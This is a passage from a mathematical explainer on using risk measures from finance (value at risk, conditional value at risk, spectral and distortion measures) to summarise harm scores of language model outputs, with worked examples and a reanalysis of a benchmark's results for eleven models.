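Setting this probability equal to $q$ gives a VaR of about $2^{1/\alpha}\,q^{-1/\alpha}$ for the total, compared with $2\,q^{-1/\alpha}$ for the sum of the two separate VaRs. VaR is therefore subadditive here if $2^{1/\alpha} < 2$, which requires $\alpha > 1$. With $\alpha = 2$, the total has about 1.41 times the VaR of one loss. With $\alpha = 1/2$, it has about four times the VaR of one loss, which is twice the sum of the separate VaRs, so subadditivity fails.

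Daníelsson and colleagues prove that the result also holds for losses that depend on each other, provided their joint tail follows a power law with an index above 1 and the level is high enough. The condition on the index excludes less than it seems to, because an index below 1 implies an infinite mean, which leaves CVaR undefined too.

They also checked real data from 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 stocks, with 5,000 daily returns for each stock, and found no violation of subadditivity at the 99% level. At 99.9% they found 410, fewer than one pair in a hundred. They attribute such violations to estimation, since a 99.9% quantile of 5,000 returns depends on about five observations. When they fitted a power law to the tail instead, the count fell to 89 or 59, depending on how much of the tail they used.

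This answers the objection well for stock returns but much less well for harm scores, because a score that cannot exceed 100 has no power-law tail and the theorem does not apply. The theorem works because fat-tailed losses come in all sizes, so doubling the chance of a large loss raises the quantile by a moderate factor. If the only scores are 0 and 100, a small rise in the chance of harm can move the quantile from 0 to 100.

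Daníelsson and colleagues themselves give a counterexample of this kind. Two investments each have ordinary fluctuations and a 0.9% chance of an additional loss of 10. At the 99% level, each has a VaR of 3.1, but together they have a VaR of 9.8. They note that this is especially relevant to credit risk, where a borrower usually repays and occasionally defaults. A language model that is usually harmless and occasionally harmful is more like the borrower than a stock.

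Raising the level does help in the example of two calls, where subadditivity fails only at levels above 92.16% and up to 96%. At any higher level, each call has a VaR of 100. But the evaluator would need to know the failure rate to pick such a level, and the range of levels where subadditivity fails grows with the number of calls. For the agent with 100 steps, it runs from about 90.5% to 99.9%, which includes every level in common use. The defense may still apply where evaluators measure harm on a scale without a ceiling, such as the money users lose by following bad advice.

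### A measure that needs only the order of scores

All the arithmetic so far treats a harm score as an amount. That requires at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in harm, so going from 2 to 3 adds as much harm as going from 8 to 9. On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning, so relabeling the scores loses nothing as long as the order stays the same.

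Many harm scores are probably ordinal. Chen and colleagues point out that machine scores have no inherent scale, and that the reward scores used to train language models on human preferences capture only which answers people prefer. *Ordinal data* (2025), a post on the statistics blog notstatschat, uses a medical example to show why this matters when an evaluator compares whole distributions. A death is worse than a heart attack, but we can't tell from that ranking whether it is worse than two heart attacks, ten or fifty.

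VaR gets by with the order alone. Let $\varphi$ be any continuous increasing function that converts old scores into new ones. Then

$$\operatorname{VaR}_p(\varphi(X)) = \varphi(\operatorname{VaR}_p(X)).$$

Relabeling doesn't change the order of the outputs, so the same output stays in position 950 with a new label. If two evaluators' judges put all the outputs in the same order but space the scores differently, the evaluators will therefore still agree about which model has the higher VaR.

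Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved a converse. He showed that this property, which he called ordinal covariance, characterizes quantiles when combined with two other conditions. One is a technical form of continuity. The other is that a distribution with a larger share of outputs above every threshold never gets a lower value. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, showed that neither extra condition is needed if the measure is law invariant and the equation holds for every continuous increasing function, including functions that are flat in places.

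Model B shows why no other kind of measure satisfies the equation. Its CVaR at 95% is 20, a score that none of its outputs received. If we stretch the scale between 0 and 100 so that 20 becomes 40 and the endpoints stay fixed, no output's score changes. The CVaR is therefore still 20, but the equation requires it to be 40. A measure that satisfies the equation can therefore never return a value inside a gap in the scores.

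It remains to show that the measure uses the same quantile for every distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the measure returns some value $p$, which is the $p$-quantile of that spread. If a distribution $F$ has no gaps, relabeling the scores with $F^{-1}$ turns the even spread into $F$, and by the equation the measure then returns $F^{-1}(p)$, the $p$-quantile of $F$. Most of the work in the proof by Fadina and colleagues is handling distributions with gaps.

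An evaluator who is confident that each additional point adds more harm than the one before has partial knowledge of the scale, but this knowledge does not admit more measures. *Quantiles and Medians* (2005), an earlier working paper, found that the characterization holds even if the equation is required only for concave functions, where each point adds less than the one before. Reversing the sign of all scores gives the same result for convex functions, where each point adds more.

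Fadina and colleagues also have a version for evaluators who want only a ranking. Suppose the ranking depends only on the distributions, every distribution is exactly as bad as some constant score, and applying a continuous increasing function to the scores never reverses a comparison. Then, unless the ranking rates all models equally bad or rates more harm as better, it must compare models by a quantile of their scores. This can be any quantile from the lowest score to the highest. Rostek, in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, notes that the two extremes are familiar rules that judge an option by its worst or best possible outcome.

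Two more invented models, D and E, have outputs scored from 1 to 10. The worst 5% of D's outputs all score 6. Half of E's worst 5% score 3 and the other half score 8. All other outputs of both models score 1. Suppose each additional point doubles the actual harm, so that a score of $s$ stands for a harm of $2^s$.

| Measure | Scale | Model D | Model E | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 95% | Points | 6 | 5.5 | D |
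| CVaR at 95% | Harm doubles with each point | 64 | 132 | E |
| VaR at 96% | Points | 6 | 3 | D |
| VaR at 96% | Harm doubles with each point | 64 | 8 | D |

CVaR rates D as more harmful on one scale and E on the other, because an average depends on how far 8 is from 6 and 3. VaR at 96% rates D as more harmful on both scales, and would on any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

This does not show that D is worse, because at 98% VaR is 6 for D and 8 for E, which makes E worse on every scale. As notstatschat explains, two ordinal distributions compare the same way under every scoring only if their distribution functions do not cross. These two cross, since more of D's outputs score above 3 but more of E's score above 6. The post's strict conclusion is that most such comparisons are undefined. VaR gives an answer because the evaluator has chosen a level, and that choice determines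 whether E's mild failures or its severe ones count. The distribution functions of models A, B and C also cross, which is why each could look worst at some level.

Value at risk ignores severity beyond its threshold for the same reason that it doesn't depend on the scale, which is that it uses only the order of the scores. An evaluator therefore cannot fix the first property and keep the second. On an ordinal scale, the subadditivity axiom cannot even be stated, because adding two ranks has no meaning. But the problem with the two calls remains even if a team records only whether harm occurred. Each call still passes a test that allows harm in 5% of cases, and the task that combines them still fails it.

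## Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outputs

Value at risk (VaR) marks where the tail begins and ignores how bad the outputs beyond that point are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages them. At level $p$, it is the average of all the quantiles above $p$:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Conditional value at risk at the 95% level, for 1,000 outputs, is the mean of the 50 highest scores. Acerbi and Tasche call the same quantity expected shortfall and show that it is coherent for any loss distribution with a finite mean.

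| Model | Mean | CVaR at 90% | CVaR at 95% | CVaR at 97.5% | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

CVaR at 99% separates the three models, although their means are equal. CVaR at 95% separates model A from the other two, but B and C tie. All the harm from B and C lies in their worst 5% of outputs, so CVaR at 95% divides each model's total harm by 50 instead of 1,000, which gives 20 times the mean. The same holds for every model that scores above 0 on fewer than 5% of its outputs, so if all the models under comparison fail that rarely, CVaR at 95% ranks them exactly as the mean does. An evaluator needs a level above 98% to tell B from C.

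If a judge gives only scores of 0 and 1, CVaR at any level gives no information beyond the failure rate. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests in the test by Angell and colleagues, so its CVaR at 95% was 0.32. Any model that fails on 5% or more of requests gets a CVaR of 1 at that level.

CVaR is never below VaR at the same level, so a limit on CVaR also limits VaR, but the reverse is not true. If the developer of model A met the VaR target by making fifty harmful outputs harmless and raising the harm of the other fifty to 100, CVaR would rise from 10 to 100.

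CVaR also changes continuously with the level, as Acerbi and Tasche prove. Model B's CVaR rises from 91 at 98.9% to 100 at 99% and stays there, with no jump like the one in its VaR.

Acerbi and Tasche cite a result of the mathematician Freddy Delbaen that CVaR is the smallest coherent, law-invariant measure that never falls below VaR. Model B, whose VaR at 95% is 0, illustrates why. Suppose a task makes six calls, each with model B's distribution of harm, and no two calls fail in the same task. Some call then fails in 6% of tasks, so the total harm has a VaR of 100, and any such measure must assign the total a risk of at least 100. By subadditivity, the risks of the six calls must add up to at least that much. Law invariance makes these risks equal, so each is at least 16.7.

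A denser arrangement gives a tighter bound. Suppose 51 calls fail only within the same 5.1% of tasks, with exactly ten failing in each of those tasks. The total harm is then 1,000 per task, so each call has a risk of at least $1000/51$, or 19.6. Still denser arrangements bring the bound arbitrarily close to 20, which is model B's CVaR.

### The Basel Committee's change of measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision made VaR a regulatory standard in 1996, but its revised standard for market risk, published in January 2016, bases capital on expected shortfall at 97.5% instead of VaR at 99%. The Committee's main reason was that VaR does not capture tail risk. Under the old standard, two banks with the same 99% quantile needed the same capital, even if one of them stood to lose far more in the worst 1% of cases.

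The Committee lowered the level so that ordinary portfolios would need roughly as much capital as before. For a normal distribution, VaR at 99% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and CVaR at 97.5% lies 2.34 above it. The Committee also expected the lower level to give steadier results, since an average over the worst 2.5% of losses uses more observations than a quantile at 99%. It kept VaR for checking banks' models against their later losses. CVaR is less convenient for this, because checking VaR only requires counting the losses that exceed it, and no penalty rule of the kind Wang and Ziegel studied rewards an honest forecast of CVaR alone.

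The choice of risk measure matters little when losses are normally distributed. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) shows that among portfolios with the same expected return and normal losses, the one with the lowest VaR also has the lowest CVaR and the lowest variance. Harm scores are far from normal, so the choice matters for them. VaR at 99% is 10 for model A, 0 for B and 50 for C, which makes B look safest. CVaR at 97.5% is 10 for A and 40 for both B and C, which ties B for worst.

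### Ties and the common formula

Textbooks and papers often define CVaR as the mean of the scores at or above VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev use this definition in their 1999 paper, but they assume that the distribution has no jumps and leave the other cases to later work. The definition is correct under that assumption, because exactly 5% of outcomes then lie at or above the 95% quantile, but it can be badly wrong when many outputs share a score.

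| Model | VaR at 95% | Mean of scores at or above VaR | Mean of scores above VaR | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | undefined | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 50 | 20 |

Model B's VaR at 95% is 0, and none of its outputs scores below 0, so the common formula averages all 1,000 outputs and returns the plain mean, 1. It does the same for model C. Model A therefore looks ten times as risky as either of them, although its CVaR is half of theirs. Averaging only the scores strictly above VaR overstates model B's CVaR as 100, because it leaves out the forty harmless outputs that belong to the worst 5%. It gives no value for model A, which has no scores above its VaR.

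CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the scores above it:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p = \lambda\operatorname{VaR}_p + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid X > \operatorname{VaR}_p], \qquad \lambda = \frac{F(\operatorname{VaR}_p)-p}{1-p}.$$

For model B, $\lambda = (0.99-0.95)/0.05 = 0.8$, so CVaR is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 100 = 20$. Probabilists call a block of outcomes that share one value an atom, and *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the weights as the result of CVaR "splitting the atom" at VaR. Model B's atom is the 99% of outputs that score 0. CVaR uses four percentage points of it to fill the 5% tail and leaves out the other 95.

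The common formula is also incoherent, as an example from Acerbi and Tasche shows. Two model calls each cause a harm of 100 in 4% of tasks and never fail in the same task. For each call, VaR at 95% is 0, and the formula returns the mean, 4. For the total, harm occurs in 8% of tasks, VaR is 100, and the formula returns 100, far above the sum $4 + 4 = 8$. CVaR gives 80 for each call and 100 for the total. Acerbi and Tasche remark that the example is less academic than it looks, since the two harms could be the defaults of two risky bonds.

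Artzner and colleagues had already proposed a coherent replacement, the worst conditional expectation, which is the largest mean over any set of cases whose total probability exceeds 5%. But its value depends on how finely the evaluator divides the cases. Suppose she distinguishes only three cases for the two calls: the first fails, the second fails, or neither does. The first call fails on only 4% of tasks, so she has to add another whole case to exceed 5%. Adding the second call's failures gives the largest mean harm from the first call, 50. If she divides the tasks where neither call fails into small enough groups, she needs to add only a little over 1% of tasks, and the value approaches 80. Acerbi and Tasche show that CVaR is the largest value the worst conditional expectation can reach over all such divisions, so CVaR depends only on the distribution of scores.

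An evaluator can compute conditional value at risk by sorting the scores and averaging the worst 5%, giving the last score included a fractional weight when 5% of the total is not a whole number. With 901 prompts, 5% is 45.05, so the 45 worst scores count in full and the next one has a weight of 0.05.

### The minimization formula

The definition seems to require finding VaR before CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to compute both at once:

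$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-t,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

Here $t$ is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which scores exceed $t$, with scores below $t$ counting as 0.

Raising $t$ by a small amount $\delta$ increases the first term by $\delta$. It also reduces the excess of every output above the threshold by $\delta$, so the average excess shrinks by $\delta$ times the share of outputs above $t$, and the second term shrinks by that amount divided by $1-p$. When $p$ is 95%, the sum therefore falls as $t$ rises until only 5% of outputs lie above it, and then grows. The minimum is at the 95% quantile, which is VaR.

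It remains to find the value there. The quantiles up to $p$ are at most VaR and contribute no excess, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\operatorname{VaR}_p,0)\big] = \int_p^1 \big(F^{-1}(u) - \operatorname{VaR}_p\big)\,du.$$

Dividing by $1-p$ gives the average of the quantiles above $p$, minus $\operatorname{VaR}_p$. Adding $t = \operatorname{VaR}_p$ gives CVaR. This argument allows ties, and Acerbi and Tasche prove the formula for the general case.

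For model B at 95%, the sum is $t + 20 \times 0.01 \times (100-t)$, or $20 + 0.8t$, for any threshold from 0 to 100. The minimum is 20, at $t = 0$. At 99%, the sum is $t + 100 \times 0.01 \times (100 - t)$, which is 100 for every threshold in that range. Model B's VaR at 99% is hard to define because every threshold in the range is a candidate for the quantile, but CVaR is 100 whichever one is used.

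The formula is also closely related to the penalties for forecasting a quantile, which at 95% are 0.95 per point of excess and 0.05 per point of shortfall. Some algebra turns the average penalty for a forecast $t$ into

$$(1-p)\left(t + \frac{1}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-t,0)\big] - \mathbb{E}[X]\right).$$

The lowest possible average penalty is therefore 5% of the gap between CVaR and the mean. For model A this is $0.05 \times (10 - 1) = 0.45$, the average penalty for its correct forecast of 10.

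Any threshold gives an upper limit on the CVaR of the sampled scores, so a wrong guess can make the number too high but never too low. For example, a threshold of 10 for model B at 95% gives 28. For a sample of outputs, the sum consists of straight segments and has no local minimum apart from its lowest value, so a simple search finds the minimum. Rockafellar and Uryasev also turn the minimization into a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly. They give each sampled loss its own variable for the excess, which must be at least 0 and at least the loss minus the threshold $t$.

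They developed the formula mainly to reduce CVaR, not to measure it. Lowering CVaR directly is awkward because each change to a model's settings can move VaR and so change which outputs belong to the tail. With the formula, a developer can adjust the settings and the threshold together, and the lowest joint value is the lowest CVaR. Only outputs above the threshold affect the second term. With a threshold of 50, lowering a score by one point reduces the term by the same amount whether the score is 60 or 100. In finance, this joint problem is often convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. When training a neural network, a local minimum may not be the global one, but the lowest joint value is still the lowest CVaR.

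Fixing the threshold also simplifies tasks with many steps. Bäuerle and Glauner describe how minimizing the CVaR of a total cost then becomes an ordinary problem of minimizing an expected cost step by step, as long as the decision maker keeps track of the cost so far. With harm as the cost and a threshold of 50, an agent that has already caused a harm of 45 exceeds the threshold by 5 if it causes 10 more, while an agent that has caused none stays below it.

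### The worst reweighting of the test

Like every coherent measure, CVaR is the largest mean harm over a set of alternative probabilities. At the 95% level, the set contains every reweighting that makes no case more than 20 times as frequent as in the original data.

Each of 1,000 outputs starts with a weight of 1/1,000, and the cap allows up to 1/50. Moving weight to a more harmful output never lowers the mean, so the worst reweighting gives 1/50 to each of the 50 most harmful outputs and nothing to the rest. The result is the average harm of those 50. In general, the cap is $1/(1-p)$ times the original weight, which is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

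This offers a way to choose the level. The prompts in a test rarely have the same mix as the prompts that users send. If an evaluator is confident that no kind of case will be more than five times as common after release as in the test, she can use a level of 80%. All three models then have a CVaR of 5, because their harmful outputs can become five times as common, which raises each mean fivefold. At 95%, where the cap is 20, model A's CVaR is only 10, because a tenth of its outputs are already harmful and that share cannot exceed 100%. Model B's harmful outputs can go from 1% to 20% of its outputs, for a mean of 20. At 99%, all of model B's outputs can be harmful.

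Reweighting outputs can overstate the harm that a change in users could cause, though. Suppose again that model B's outputs come from 100 prompts with ten outputs each. If one prompt draws all ten scores of 100, making that prompt 20 times as common raises the mean to 20. If ten prompts each draw a score of 100 once in ten tries, no change in users can raise the mean above 10, because even those prompts mostly get harmless replies. To allow only for a change in users, the evaluator can average the scores for each prompt and then take the CVaR of those averages, which gives 20 in the first case and 10 in the second.

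This interpretation can also understate the risk. Reweighting cannot add kinds of requests that the test lacks, and a cap of 20 does not account for an attacker who finds one failing prompt and sends it repeatedly.

### CVaR for eleven language models

SHARP, an evaluation by Abhishek and colleagues, uses CVaR at 95% as its main safety statistic. Its 901 prompts test how a model handles questions about groups defined by, for example, race, religion or disability. Eleven models each answered every prompt once. Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, then graded every answer without being told which model wrote it.

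The judges graded four kinds of harm: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which covers false or unsound claims. For each kind, the researchers turned each judge's answers into a score between 0 and 1 and combined the three scores with a formula that favors the harshest. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the combined score is 0.78, compared with a plain average of 0.33.

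They then merged the four kinds of harm as if each were an independent chance of failure:

$$H = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)(1-h_4).$$

Four scores of 0.5 give $H = 0.94$. The final score, which Abhishek and colleagues call cumulative log-risk, is $-\log(1-H)$, with a tiny constant added to avoid $\log 0$. They use the common formula for CVaR, the mean of the scores at or above VaR, but ties caused no problem here. For every model, answers to 46 of the 901 prompts (5.11%) were at or above the model's VaR.

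The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last, calculated from the first two, is the share of a model's total log-risk that comes from its 46 worst prompts.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR of log-risk | CVaR of $H$ | Share from the worst prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 | 43% |
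| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 0.984 | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 0.994 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 0.994 | 23% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 0.995 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 0.998 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 | 20% |

No pair of models in this table fits the claim in the paper's abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Among the pairs with a twofold gap in CVaR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the closest means, and those differ by a factor of 2.8. The paper also describes the gaps between models as much larger in CVaR than in the mean. This is true in absolute terms, since CVaR spans 6.7 points and the mean spans 2.0. The relative gap is larger in the mean, because the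 riskiest model has almost 14 times the mean of the safest but only five times its CVaR.

gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both the mean and CVaR, though Abhishek and colleagues present them as an example of a "decision flip", a pair that the mean treats as nearly equal and CVaR orders differently. The two models' means differ by 7% and their CVaRs by 8%, and the researchers' interval for the CVaR difference, from −0.23 to 1.25, includes zero.

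Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places when the models are ranked by CVaR instead of the mean, and their CVaRs are 8% apart. The paper recommends setting a limit on CVaR and excluding every model above it. Unless that limit falls between 3.50 and 3.78, some limit on the mean would admit the same models.

The last column suggests why a tail measure may add less as models get safer. The worst prompts account for a fifth of the riskiest model's total log-risk and more than half of the safest model's. If they accounted for all of it, CVaR at 95% would be a fixed multiple of the mean, as it is for models B and C. Evaluators would probably need a higher level to learn more about the tails of models like Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at 99%, CVaR would average only about nine of the 901 prompts.

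CVaR makes more difference when comparing kinds of harm within a model. Epistemic unreliability has the highest mean score of the four kinds for all eleven models, but bias has the highest CVaR for nine of them. Developers of those nine models who looked only at the means would work on false claims first, although the most severe answers involve bias. This comparison assumes that equal bias and epistemic scores are equally bad. That is doubtful because the bias score includes a factor that can raise it by up to half when the bias is explicit or involves several group identities at once, and the epistemic score has no such factor.

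The logarithm also gives a more direct way to find the source of the worst harm. It turns the product in $H$ into a sum, so each answer's log-risk is made up of four parts, one per kind of harm. Averaging each part over the same 46 prompts splits the model's CVaR exactly into four contributions. Bias contributes most for eight models and epistemic unreliability for three, including GPT-4o. These figures contradict the paper's claim elsewhere that worst-case harm is "epistemically driven".

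The rankings do not depend much on any one judge. Dropping GPT-5.1 leaves the order of the models unchanged, and dropping either of the other two judges reverses the order of three of the 55 pairs. This is somewhat reassuring, since two of the judges are also among the models tested and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. Abhishek and colleagues caution that a low score may come from refusals, because a model that declines to answer produces little that a judge can mark as harmful.

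### Averaging scores that are only ordered

Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as only "ordinally meaningful", but their method also relies on the distances between scores. When they convert a judge's rating from 1 to 10 into a number between 0 and 1, they assume equal intervals between adjacent ratings, as they acknowledge. CVaR then averages the final scores, so its value depends on their spacing.

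Their results include an example where the choice of scale changes which model looks riskier. The logarithm preserves the order of any two answers, so log-risk and $H$ rank individual answers the same way. Yet Qwen3 looks riskier than Gemini 2.5 Pro by the CVaR of log-risk (3.895 against 3.868) and safer by the CVaR of $H$ (0.967 against 0.971). The logarithm spreads out scores near 1, so Qwen3 probably has a few extremely bad answers in a tail that is otherwise slightly milder. The mean has the same weakness, since Mistral Large has a higher mean log-risk than DeepSeek Chat but a lower mean $H$ (0.413 against 0.434).

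These reversals are small, and the data cannot separate either pair by CVaR. The sizes of the gaps change much more. The paper reports that DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large have more than three times the worst-case harm of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measured by $H$, they have 1.3 times as much.

Abhishek and colleagues prefer the log scale because $H$ saturates. Nearly all the models have a CVaR of $H$ above 0.96, which makes them hard to tell apart. But spreading the models out does not by itself make a scale a better measure of harm. The log scale is more accurate if an answer with an $H$ of 0.998 does several times the damage of one with 0.97, but it exaggerates the differences between models in the tail if the first answer does hardly more damage than the second. The study did not collect evidence about the damage such answers do to people, which would be needed to choose between the scales.

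The ranking of the models is more stable than the gaps between them. Moving the level to 90% or 97.5% reverses the order of one pair in each case, and replacing the log-risk with the largest of the four harm scores reverses four of the 55 pairs. But a developer who sets a limit on CVaR must choose a scale, and that choice can decide whether a model near the limit passes. A limit of 3.88 on the log-risk would admit Gemini 2.5 Pro and exclude Qwen3, while a limit of 0.969 on $H$ would do the reverse.

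## Spectral and distortion measures, a weight for every rank

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) weights all outputs in the tail equally and ignores the rest. At the 95% level, models B and C therefore tie, although B's worst outputs are twice as harmful as C's. Model A's CVaR would also stay the same if the scores of its 900 harmless outputs all rose from 0 to 5. An evaluator who objects to either result can let an output's weight depend on its rank from least to most harmful.

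### A weight for each quantile

A spectral measure is a weighted average of the quantiles:

$$R_\varphi(X) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(q)\,\varphi(q)\,dq.$$

The function $\varphi$, called the spectrum, gives each quantile its weight. It is never negative, it never decreases as $q$ rises toward the worst outputs, and the area under it is 1. The definition comes from Acerbi's *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (2001). He worked with investment gains, where the worst outcomes have the lowest values, so his weights never increase as $q$ rises. He also called $\varphi$ the risk aversion function, because each investor can choose it to match their own attitude to risk.

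A simple example is $\varphi(q) = 2q$, which rises from 0 at the least harmful output to 2 at the most harmful. With 1,000 sorted outputs, the one in position $i$ gets a weight of $(2i-1)/1{,}000{,}000$, so the worst output counts almost twice as much as it does in the mean. Model B's ten harmful outputs are in positions 991 to 1,000, and their weights add up to 0.0199, so its risk is $0.0199 \times 100 = 1.99$. The same calculation gives 1.90 for model A and 1.98 for model C. (This measure is also the expected score of the worse of two randomly drawn outputs.)

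With this spectrum, changes outside the tail do affect the risk. If model A's harmless outputs scored 5 instead of 0, its risk would rise from 1.90 to 5.95.

### Inflating the probabilities of bad outcomes

Insurance mathematicians arrived at the same kind of measure through work on pricing. In *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (1999), the actuary Shaun Wang priced a risk by distorting the probabilities of losses and then taking the mean under the new probabilities.

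The method relies on another way to write the mean. For a score that is never negative, the mean is the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \int_0^\infty P(X > t)\,dt.$$

For model C, the probability of exceeding $t$ is 2% for every threshold from 0 up to 50 and zero from there on, so the area is $0.02 \times 50 = 1$. A distortion measure changes each probability before taking the area:

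$$R_g(X) = \int_0^\infty g\big(P(X > t)\big)\,dt.$$

The distortion function $g$ never decreases and has $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$, so it leaves the probabilities of impossible and certain events unchanged.

Suppose $g$ is the square root. Model C's 2% becomes 14.1%, and its risk is $50 \times 0.141 = 7.1$. Model B's 1% becomes 10%, for a risk of 10, and model A's 10% becomes 31.6%, for a risk of 3.2. The square root multiplies a probability of 1% by ten and a probability of 10% by only about three, so it raises the weight of rare harms the most.

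### Two descriptions of one measure

The two definitions look different, but they group the same quantities in different ways. Suppose a model has ten outputs that score 100, ninety that score 10 and 900 that score 0. One output in ten exceeds any threshold below 10, and one in a hundred exceeds any threshold from 10 up to 100. The distortion measure is therefore

$$10\,g(0.10) + 90\,g(0.01) = 100\,g(0.01) + 10\,\big[g(0.10) - g(0.01)\big].$$

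The right-hand side is a weighted average of the scores. The worst 1% of outputs share a total weight of $g(0.01)$, and the next 9% share $g(0.10) - g(0.01)$. When $g$ is the square root, these weights are 0.1 and 0.216, and both sides equal 12.2.

Wang and Ziegel do the same regrouping for general distributions through integration by parts. So $g(u)$ is the total weight of the worst share $u$ of outputs, and the spectrum is the rate at which that total grows:

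$$g(u) = \int_{1-u}^1 \varphi(q)\,dq, \qquad \varphi(q) = g'(1-q).$$

For $\varphi(q) = 2q$, this gives $g(u) = 2u - u^2$, which turns model B's 1% into 1.99%.

The mean, value at risk (VaR) and CVaR all belong to this family. In the table, $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z = \Phi^{-1}(q)$ is its $q$-quantile.

| Measure | Distortion $g(u)$ | Spectrum $\varphi(q)$ | A | B | C |
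|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $u$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VaR at 95% | 0 up to $u = 0.05$, then 1 | all weight at $q = 0.95$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 95% | $\min(20u, 1)$ | 0 up to $q = 0.95$, then 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Linear spectrum | $2u - u^2$ | $2q$ | 1.90 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Square-root distortion | $\sqrt{u}$ | $1/(2\sqrt{1-q})$ | 3.2 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Wang transform, $\lambda = 1$ | $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(u) + 1)$ | $e^{z - 1/2}$ | 3.9 | 9.2 | 7.3 |

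The last three measures separate B from C, which CVaR at 95% does not.

VaR is a distortion measure but not a spectral one. Its distortion function $g$ jumps from 0 to 1, which puts all the weight on a single quantile, so no ordinary function can serve as its spectrum. The jump also explains why model B's VaR at 99% can be either 0 or 100. Exactly 1% of B's outputs are harmful, and $g$ for VaR at 99% jumps at 1%. As Wang and Ziegel note, setting $g(0.01) = 0$ gives the lower quantile, and setting it to 1 gives the upper one.

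According to Wang and Ziegel, the economists Yaari (1987) and Schmeidler (1989) introduced distortion measures to decision theory, and the measures later appeared in insurance pricing and then in finance. Acerbi learned of the connection late, and reports that Dirk Tasche pointed him to an "amazingly similar" theorem in a 1995 insurance paper that predates the coherence axioms.

### Why worse ranks must not get less weight

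Every distortion measure is monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous, because the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Only subadditivity depends on the shape of $g$.

Suppose a task makes two model calls. Both fail together in a share $s$ of tasks, and each also fails alone in a further share $\varepsilon$. A failure causes a harm of 100. Each call then has a risk of $100\,g(s+\varepsilon)$. The total harm is at least 100 in a share $s + 2\varepsilon$ of tasks and reaches 200 in a share $s$, so its risk is $100\,g(s+2\varepsilon) + 100\,g(s)$. Subadditivity requires

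$$g(s+2\varepsilon) - g(s+\varepsilon) \le g(s+\varepsilon) - g(s).$$

Each additional slice of probability can therefore add no more weight than the slice before it, so $g$ must be concave. Since $g$ accumulates weight starting from the worst output, the weights must never rise from worse outputs to milder ones. This argument simplifies Acerbi's proof, in which two harms swap places on neighboring ranks. VaR at 95% fails the test with $s = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 4\%$, because $g(0.08) = 1$ but $g(0.04) = 0$.

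Conversely, a spectral measure is coherent if its weights never decrease toward the worst output. Such a measure gives the largest weight to the most harmful output, the next largest to the next most harmful, and so on. No other assignment of the same 1,000 weights to the 1,000 outputs gives a larger weighted total, so the measure equals the largest mean over all assignments of these weights. *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization* (Pichler, 2018) proves this equality for general distributions. The largest mean over a set of alternative probabilities is always coherent, so a distortion measure is coherent exactly when $g$ is concave. *Systemic Risk* (2019) credits this result to Wirch and Hardy (2001).

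A concave $g$ can jump only at 0. *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk* allows such a jump, which gives a fixed share of the weight to the worst-case score.

*Submodular risk measures* (2026) lists other properties equivalent to coherence for a distortion measure, including that spreading the scores out without changing their mean never lowers the risk. Model C's scores are more spread out than model A's in this sense, and model B's are more spread out than C's. So no concave distortion function can rate A worse than C, or C worse than B. VaR at 99% rates C worst and B safest, an order that no concave distortion function can produce.

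### Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs

The spectrum of CVaR at 95% is 0 up to $q = 0.95$ and 20 above it. The spectrum of the mean is 1 everywhere. Averaging the two spectra gives 0.5 up to 0.95 and 10.5 above it. The resulting measure is the average of the mean and CVaR, which is 5.5 for model A and 10.5 for models B and C.

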